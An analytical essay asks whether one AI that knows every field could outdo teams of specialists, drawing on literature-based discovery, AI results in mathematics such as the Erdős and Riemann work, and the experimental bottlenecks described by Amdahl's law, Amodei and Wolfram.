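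Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, regard this as a successful prediction. But the trial was small, and later research did little to strengthen the case. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a review that pooled trials of treatments for Raynaud's, included three trials of essential fatty acids and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. It also reported that most of the trials were of poor quality. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found only five, three of them about text mining.

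Specialists might also have thought of fish oil without Swanson. DiGiacomo and colleagues said they ran the trial because fish oil's fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a loss of blood supply, which isn't quite how Swanson reached the idea. His work on migraine is a better example. In 1988 he used eleven indirect links to predict that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, and more than twelve research groups later reported either a deficiency in patients or an improvement when they took magnesium.

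Swanson and Smalheiser think such gaps persist because specialties split when their literature becomes too large to follow. Splitting keeps each researcher's reading manageable, but it increases the number of specialties, and nobody has the job of checking what their findings imply together. Citations don't help much, because researchers can't cite a connection that nobody has noticed.

Even researchers who read each other's work can miss a connection. Earlier evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link, which apparently nobody had reported, suggesting that the drug might also make patients' thinking worse.

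### Why most combinations are worthless

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields. Twenty fields can be combined into 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. The Web of Science, a large index of journals, divides research into 251 fields, which form 31,375 pairs and about 2.6 million triples. The 15,613 journals in Uzzi and colleagues' data form about 122 million pairs.

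No person could examine so many combinations, which is a reason to want a machine. But a machine that only remembered everything would find far too many connections. Wren built a network of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms from 12.9 million medical records. He explains that a typical term is indirectly linked to most of the others because it is directly linked to at least one very common term. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of the records. When Wren ranked terms by how many connections they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. A measure he designed to favour specific connections over vague ones ranked it lower, at 1,512th.

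To see how good a scientist's judgement must be, suppose that one in 10,000 possible connections is worth pursuing, and that she recognises 90% of the good ones but wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, she will approve 90 good ones and 9,999 bad ones, so more than 99% of the projects she approves will fail. For even about half of them to succeed, she would have to wrongly approve only about one in 10,000 bad connections.

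Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, listed the words that occurred in the titles of both literatures, after discarding about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert then had to decide which shared words meant anything. In *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery*, Sebastian and Smalheiser (2023) were still asking for systems that could judge which gaps are worth bridging. The language models that puzzled Patel knew so much but connected so little of it, apparently because they had too little of this judgement.

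### Limits that a machine could avoid

When a person who has spent thirty years learning a subject dies, most of her knowledge is lost. Her successor must start again, with more to learn. An AI doesn't have to retire, and developers can keep its file for as long as they have somewhere to store it.

Humans and AI models differ even more clearly in reading speed. The Web of Science adds more than 1.4 million articles a year, according to *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*. If each article took an hour to read, 700 people would need a working year of 2,000 hours to read them all. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 10,000 tokens per article, a year's articles come to 14 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about a thousand times as many. A model doesn't reliably remember everything in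 its training text, but it can look up an article when it needs one.

Talking to colleagues also takes time and effort. Twenty specialists from different fields need 190 conversations to compare every pair of fields. Many of these conversations will be frustrating because a biologist, for example, doesn't know which of her facts would interest a physicist, and the physicist doesn't know what to ask. An AI that knows both subjects can skip the conversation.

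Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital minds also have an advantage in that identical copies can share what they learn. In 2023 he gave this as one reason for suspecting that digital minds may be a better form of intelligence than ours. Suppose a thousand identical copies of a model each read a different thousandth of a library. A program calculates how each copy's numerical weights should change in response to what it read, averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. Every copy thereby learns from the whole library.

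Identical copies of an AI model can share what they learn by exchanging connection strengths, because each connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same connections, so even if a surgeon could set the connections in your brain to the strengths of those in a chemist's, you wouldn't learn any chemistry. People have to use language instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information. Copies of a large model can share trillions of bits at once.

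Developers already train large models roughly this way. But Hinton's argument applies only to copies that are still being trained together, not to the separate instances that customers use. Pooling also spreads mistakes as easily as knowledge.

### What nobody has written down

An AI can't read knowledge that nobody has recorded. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say exactly how.

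Scientists rely on this kind of knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found no one who had succeeded from written information alone. The successful builders had all had personal contact with people who had already made one work.

Polanyi's own example no longer favours humans, since neural networks recognise faces very well. Nobody had to explain the rules to them, because they learned from millions of photographs. The laser builders' skill was harder to learn this way, because nobody had recorded thousands of people assembling lasers well and badly. An AI might learn such skills if laboratories filmed and measured much more of their work, but it couldn't learn them from the published literature, however much it read.

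The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that is easy to put into words but hard to collect. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he stressed the importance of knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper's information might lose its value within a month. Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather all such facts in time, whereas market prices let people respond to them without anyone knowing them all.

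An AI could follow the ships if they reported their cargoes automatically. But people would still have to agree to share the information, and the shipper has a good reason to refuse, because his profit depends on knowing something his competitors don't. If "all specialists" includes people like him, then premise 2 of the original argument, that a single AI could hold everything they know, is false unless they cooperate. The premise is much more plausible if it covers only published science.

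### What teams gain from disagreement

Some of the 190 conversations that a single mind avoids would have been useful, because people who disagree can correct each other. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the rule allows any letter on the back of the 4.

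The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when a member could solve it alone, about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would have solved it. Some groups must therefore have reached the right answer by arguing, even though no member would have found it alone. The experiment included only about 20 groups, and a logic puzzle is easier to settle by argument than most scientific questions.

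An AI's developers could try to get the same benefit by having several copies criticise each other's work. This would catch careless slips, since copies don't all make the same ones. A model from another company or a human specialist would probably be better at finding the blind spots that copies share.

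## What AI systems have done across fields

In May 2026 an AI model settled a famous question in geometry with tools from number theory. In the blog essay *The Last Renaissance Man*, JonLuca takes this as a sign that AI could bring expertise from every field to a single problem, which he says nobody has done since Leibniz. The result is the best-documented evidence for this claim, because the mathematicians who checked it also explained why people had missed it.

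### A geometry problem solved with number theory

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a denser grid gives more. On a large grid with unit spacing, most points have 16 other points at a distance of √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. By using numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

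OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is large only for enormous n, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n has 72 digits.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with numbers from larger systems, which have 2f whole-number coordinates instead of two. It took all the numbers below a fixed size and projected them onto the plane. The number of points is then at most A^f, and the number of pairs one unit apart is at least about B^f, where A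 and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, the exponent relating pairs to points stays above 1 however large f becomes. This requires systems with many numbers of absolute value 1, because each of them gives points another neighbour one unit away. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to show that suitable systems exist.

A single general-purpose model produced the mathematics in one run. People at OpenAI had included the problem in a set of Erdős's questions they were using to test the model, and they later improved the write-up with the company's coding assistant. Outside mathematicians then checked the argument by reading it. A later project translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The original was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the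 paper could cite, as Epoch AI explains.

### Breadth or patience

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, thinks a person would have needed four things to find the proof:

1. Enough interest to spend a long time on the problem.
2. A willingness to try to disprove something Erdős believed.
3. Confidence that other number systems were worth exploring.
4. Enough class field theory, the relevant part of number theory, to recognise that the construction would work.

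Only the fourth condition, knowing the number theory, clearly requires knowledge of another field. If one in ten good mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. If they all knew the number theory, that would rise only to one in 1,000.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience also suggests that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. He knew the number theory and had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a family of number systems. He thought of letting the systems grow but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin points out that the natural approach, taking larger and larger sets of points from a single system, gives Erdős's old bound whichever system you choose, so you have no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better. The model still tried letting the systems grow. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning,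 reports that it ran through ideas from many areas and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample.

Melanie Matchett Wood doubts that the problem was beyond people. She believes that mathematicians with the same expertise as the companion paper's team would have found a counterexample if they had searched for as long as that team spent studying the model's. But nobody had reason to assemble such a group. On her account, the AI did, with much less effort, something specialists could have done together. This still satisfies the restated breadth premise, which requires only that an AI do such tasks sooner or more cheaply than a team.

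Her imaginary team has an unfair advantage because it knows to look for a counterexample. A fairer comparison would give the team only the question. Timothy Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem, never considered trying to disprove it, and he counts "look for a counterexample" as the first hint an expert would need.

### From one problem to hundreds

In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A model found the solutions, helped people prepare the manuscripts, and then wrote a Lean proof of each solution. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes a statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) was struck by results on circuits, groups and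 lattices, and by one on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI can't have used thousands of agents on each one.

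Roman Sauer found a clear case of transfer in two of OpenAI's solutions (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). His favourite trick for studying manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension, is to replace them with objects from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. The two solutions use this trick on problems that, he says, "could not be farther apart". Sauer had already used the trick in unexpected places himself, so the model didn't discover the connection between the two fields. But it did find two more places where the connection would help, which took the kind of judgement that Swanson's software had to leave to a human expert.

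In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that the geometry result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would have worried him more. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples, so his explanation doesn't apply to most of them.

### Ten thousand agents and one mathematician

OpenAI used a very different method on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a reward of $1 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that roughly 10,000 agents ran at once. The agents found a blowup after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing and checking a Lean proof.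 Mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine.

This is better evidence of what a large organisation of agents can do than of the value of having all knowledge in one mind. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million tokens per agent.

The agents also weren't the first to make progress. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related equations for nearly a year with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The flow they studied has no outside force acting on the fluid, whereas OpenAI's does. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumour is useful, because it means the problem is probably within reach. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), by the software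 developer Simon Willison, quotes both sides and reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI didn't tell him whether it had trained its model on his and Alpöge's sessions.

AI systems made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in stages. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's October release ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could lie. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude.

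In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof took 17 million lines of Lean. The communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked with the AI on this proof, whereas the geometry proof of May needed no human guidance once the model had the question.

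### The problems that stayed unsolved

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems. It made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. No human mathematician has solved 6% of such a list. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failure cost as much as a success, the average cost per result, including failures, was still only about $1,100 to $11,000.

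The failures matter more for judging the breadth claim. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 problems needed ideas from two distant fields. If 93 of the 372 successes were on such problems, both shares would be 25%, and the model would have done no better on them than on the rest. A much higher share among the successes would suggest that AI's greatest advantage is in combining fields. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, complained that the company had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

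In August, Willison (2026) had also asked, in a note on *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, how many problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without success. The September effort gives a partial answer. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and a few others, and the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. P versus NP, one of the problems they tried, is still open.

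Daniel Litt, who checked the geometry proof, notes that the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. People instead choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. The AI method favours problems that have already been stated precisely, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that the greatest successes had come on Erdős's problems. The method also finds problems that are easier than their reputation suggests. Litt suspects that there are quite a few of these, partly because the people working on a problem often don't know the field that contains the answer. He thinks mathematics has missed out on some good work because of specialisation.

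### Knowing many fields and joining them

A model's success in many fields doesn't show that it combines them. A university department can solve problems in ten fields without anyone in it knowing more than one. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by GPT-6 Astra in areas as different as group theory and lattice cryptography, but each result could have used only methods from its own area.

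Many tests of AI cover several fields but don't test whether a model can combine knowledge from them. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's own field got 65% right. Experts in other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have earned 25%. By late 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90%, so a single model can outscore specialists in three sciences on questions in their own fields. But the questions don't require using chemistry to solve a problem in physics.

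Wide knowledge can also be mistaken for discovery. Before the geometry result, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved several open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website only because he didn't know of those papers, and he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Finding solutions that Bloom had missed is still useful, and resembles what Swanson did with medical papers, but it isn't new mathematics.

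For First Proof, a test from February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems from their own research and withheld their unpublished solutions, so a model could not have seen them beforehand. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's attempts were probably correct. It had at first believed another was correct too, but changed its mind. It also said that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. No department tried, so the test provides little evidence about how a model compares with a team.

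A direct test of the breadth claim would use problems that need knowledge of two distant fields. Pairs of specialists, one from each field, would work on the problems together and could talk as much as they liked. A model trained on both fields would work alone, and two models, each trained on one of the fields, would work as a pair. All three models would have the same speed and persistence, so if the model trained on both fields beat the pair of models, the advantage would come from having the knowledge in one place. Training models only for this test would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove all the chemistry from biology training data.

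### Findings that experiments confirmed

An idea in biology or chemistry usually needs a laboratory test before anyone can believe it. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 other compounds, and the researchers tested some from the top and bottom of the list. One compound that stopped the bacteria, which they named halicin, had been a candidate drug for diabetes. It cured infections in mice, including one caused by a strain of bacteria that resisted every other antibiotic the researchers tried.

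Google's AI co-scientist is a team of AI agents that runs tournaments between hypotheses. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Peltz and colleagues (2025) asked it for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug that change which genes a cell uses. Gary Peltz, who led the study, picked two other drugs. The researchers tested them all on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

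| Candidates | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics the network ranked highest | 99 | 51 |
| Antibiotics the network ranked lowest | 63 | 2 |
| Liver treatments from the AI co-scientist | 3 | 2 |
| Liver treatments from Peltz | 2 | 0 |

The antibiotic result is very unlikely to be luck, but the liver result could easily be. If two of the five treatments were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would be among the AI's three picks 30% of the time by chance. The liver idea wasn't entirely new either, since Niki and colleagues had reported in 1999 that a drug of one of these kinds suppressed the scar-forming cells of rat livers in a dish.

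Neither case is strong evidence for the breadth claim. The antibiotic network found a drug that specialists had overlooked, but it used only data on the structure of molecules and their effect on one bacterium. The co-scientist applied cancer drugs to liver disease, but pharmacologists routinely try existing drugs on other diseases.

Another test of the co-scientist used an unpublished result. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain packages of bacterial DNA get into very different species. The packages build their own protein shells but take tails from many kinds of virus, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Without access to the result, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. However, the laboratory had already shown in a 2023 paper that the packages take tails from viruses. The co-scientist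 had to work out that the tails came from many kinds of virus, a much shorter step than the laboratory had taken.

Automated systems can also make mistakes when checking their results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software used X-ray patterns to check whether each powder was the intended compound. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new material. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed.

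### Answers that a machine can check

When good ideas are rare, even a careful judge approves mostly bad ones. The proof checker Lean removes this problem for mathematics because it rejects every proof that contains a mistake. A company can run a model on thousands of problems and discard the failures without taking experts' time. Developers can also use automatic checks to choose which attempts to reinforce in post-training. Both advantages would help AI do better in mathematics than in biology, even if it reasoned equally well about both.

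Some mathematical answers are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture said that functions of a certain kind never send two points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable to find one that does. Anyone with algebra software can confirm this by putting in the points. Alpöge also used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, an expert on such spaces, calling it "so poorly written" that checking it sounds like a punishment.

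Some of AI's successes haven't been checked by a computer. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had Lean proofs for 300 of the 719 manuscripts in its October release, or about 42%. People have to read the arguments in the rest, which Wilton expects to take months. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy to confirm for OpenAI's result on the zeta function, because the statement is only nine lines long.

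In the same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must take exponentially long in the worst case. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People can still improve on AI systems' results, at least once they know that a result exists.

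Nobody can run a program to check whether a research question is worth asking. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 researchers in language processing. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the model's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the researchers' ideas 4.8. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours on one. After reviewers read the finished work, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Models newer than the one tested, which dates from 2024, may well choose better ideas. But the reviewers had overrated ideas that merely sounded good, and a better model could make that mistake harder to spot.

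Even in mathematics, the job involves more than answering questions. Nicholas Williams, replying to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at this too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical application outside mathematics for any of the October results, but he expects some once people or AI systems understand the new ideas.

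## Where knowledge must wait for experiments

The proof checker Lean can check a proof as soon as an AI has written it, but finding out how a new drug affects people over ten years requires giving it to them and waiting. Even an AI that knew every field would have to wait, because it couldn't look up the result of an experiment that nobody had done. This delay would limit how far ahead of human specialists the AI could get, but it wouldn't give them an advantage, because they have to wait too.

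### Amdahl's law

Engineers have a formula for this limit. The reference article *Amdahl's law* traces it to a conference in 1967, where the computer scientist Gene Amdahl discussed the gains from improving one part of a computer. Microsoft's *Amdahl's Law* (2005), a note for programmers, treats it as little more than a weighted average. Suppose that an AI can do a share p of a project s times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up for the whole project is therefore

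S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for results, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as the scientists would cut the total to 3.7 years. One that thinks a hundred times as fast would cut it to 3.07 years, saving another seven and a half months. Thinking even faster could save at most 26 more days, because the three years of waiting would remain, so the project could never go more than about 3.3 times as fast as it did with the scientists.

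| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | If infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

### Fewer experiments, and more at once

The formula treats p as fixed, but a clever scientist can change it. Suppose exactly one of 64 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time could take 63 weeks. A scientist who tests a mixture of half the compounds, then repeats this with whichever half contains the right one, will find it in six weeks.

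A still better method takes one week. Researchers number the compounds from 0 to 63 in binary, using six digits for each, and make six mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacteria, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1, and otherwise it is 0. This assumes that the compounds don't interfere with each other. Spending more money can sometimes save as much time as a cleverer method. A laboratory with 64 dishes, for example, could also finish in a week by testing every compound separately.

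Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consisted of six experiments of six months each. If the scientists could run all six at once, they would wait only six months. AI could then save 95% of the original time instead of 70%, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 3.3 to 20.

But some steps have to be done in order. *Limits of Parallelism and Scaling*, a section of a computing textbook, gives the example of sorting a list. Two processors can each sort half of it, but one processor must then go through both halves to merge them. Likewise, nobody can test a drug's side effects before choosing the drug.

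### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known attempt to work out where extra intelligence would stop helping. He writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots is useless once it has run out of planes. He wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task and what would run short first. His list of possible limits includes data, the speed of the outside world, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

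In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one.

To finish a single project ten times faster, AI would have to shorten at least 90% of the work. But Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries in biology don't depend on each other. If so, the field could produce more each year without finishing any one project much sooner. If each project took three years instead of ten, and laboratories ran ten times as many at once, they would finish about 33 times as many per year. They would also need far more equipment and, for medical research, far more volunteers.

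Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come much sooner. His main example is CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could turn it into a tool for editing genes.

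The history of CRISPR gene editing is weaker evidence than it looks that an AI could make discoveries just by reading. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but experimenters didn't confirm that they were part of a bacterial immune system until 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, an AI that had read everything would have lacked the crucial fact. Still, scientists took five years to get from that fact to the tool, and an AI might have seen the possibility in a week.

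Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI itself. In 2024 he expected AI to help build more powerful AI, but thought this would matter less than people imagined because the returns to intelligence diminish.

### Seven years of trials

Clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, as Teslo notes in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026). If the laboratory work took another five years, an AI that did it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven, so a new drug would arrive only 1.7 times as fast.

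She also cites Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful. The decline seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics helps companies predict which drugs will work, so better knowledge can help. But companies have also shifted towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

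Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statisticians estimate the number of patients needed in each group of a trial with the rule of thumb n = 16/d², where d is the difference between treated and untreated patients in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, while one with an effect of 0.5 needs only 64. A smaller trial can recruit its patients sooner. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But if a treatment takes two years to work, even a small trial will take at least two years, and testing a drug against ageing might take decades.

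An AI could also choose better drugs to test. Du writes in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that more than 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if no trial got shorter. But predicting what happens in people requires data about people, and trials are one of the main ways to get it.

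### When prediction replaces measurement

Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

The shapes of proteins are the best counterexample. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Biologists used to find the shape by experiment, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, which could take months or years. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and has now done so for more than 200 million proteins. Replacing slow measurements with fast calculations in this way raises p.

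AlphaFold2 produced more than a thousand predictions for every measured protein structure, but it couldn't have done so without the measurements. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent half a century measuring. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species. Biologists trusted it because it did well in a contest on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

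Du finds the same pattern in weather forecasting and medicine. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, learned from the output of fifty years of physics-based modelling. Nobody has an equivalent record of what drugs do in human bodies, and she suspects that biologists don't yet know what to measure. A physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. A human cell has around 10 billion protein molecules, which interact in at least 130,000 ways, and no one has yet found a similarly short list of numbers that describes it.

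### Systems without a shortcut

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Making the original measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Thinking harder about the same measurements wouldn't remove the error in them.

Forecasters hadn't reached this limit, though. In 2023 GraphCast forecast the weather more accurately than the leading European weather centre. A ten-day forecast took it less than a minute, compared with hours on a supercomputer.

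Stephen Wolfram argues more generally in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through all the steps. His favourite examples are cellular automata, such as a row of black and white cells that changes according to a fixed rule. In one of them, rule 30, a cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions held. Although the rule is simple, the pattern it produces looks random.

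Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of another automaton to see whether it could predict the pattern without computing every step. It predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts badly. The network had about 800,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a modern language model. A larger one might find more regularities, but if Wolfram is right, some systems have no shortcut to find. He concludes that AI will never completely "solve science".

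Wolfram may well be right, but an AI doesn't have to solve science to beat the specialists, who can't skip the steps either. An AI could also run the automaton's rule itself, as he acknowledges, and run many simulations at once. Engineers already avoid much of the difficulty by choosing designs they can predict. They can build a plane, for example, without knowing where every air molecule goes.

Some patterns may also lie between simple laws and chaos, too complicated for people to use. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, calls these "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer write like a person, and then language models learned to do it from examples. Smith suspects that AI might learn the patterns in turbulence or the economy the same way. We don't know how many such patterns exist, but if there are many, an AI could learn things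 that no team of specialists would ever have worked out.

### The easy discoveries go first

Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, doubts that the power of intelligence will keep growing. "The more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more," he writes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Intelligence works best where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and programming. People and machines therefore solve those problems first, leaving the ones where intelligence helps least.

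The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once found it easy to do first-rate work, but that even first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. In the chip industry, doubling the density of components takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Copying a trained model avoids having to teach each new researcher what is already known, but it doesn't make the next discovery any easier to find.

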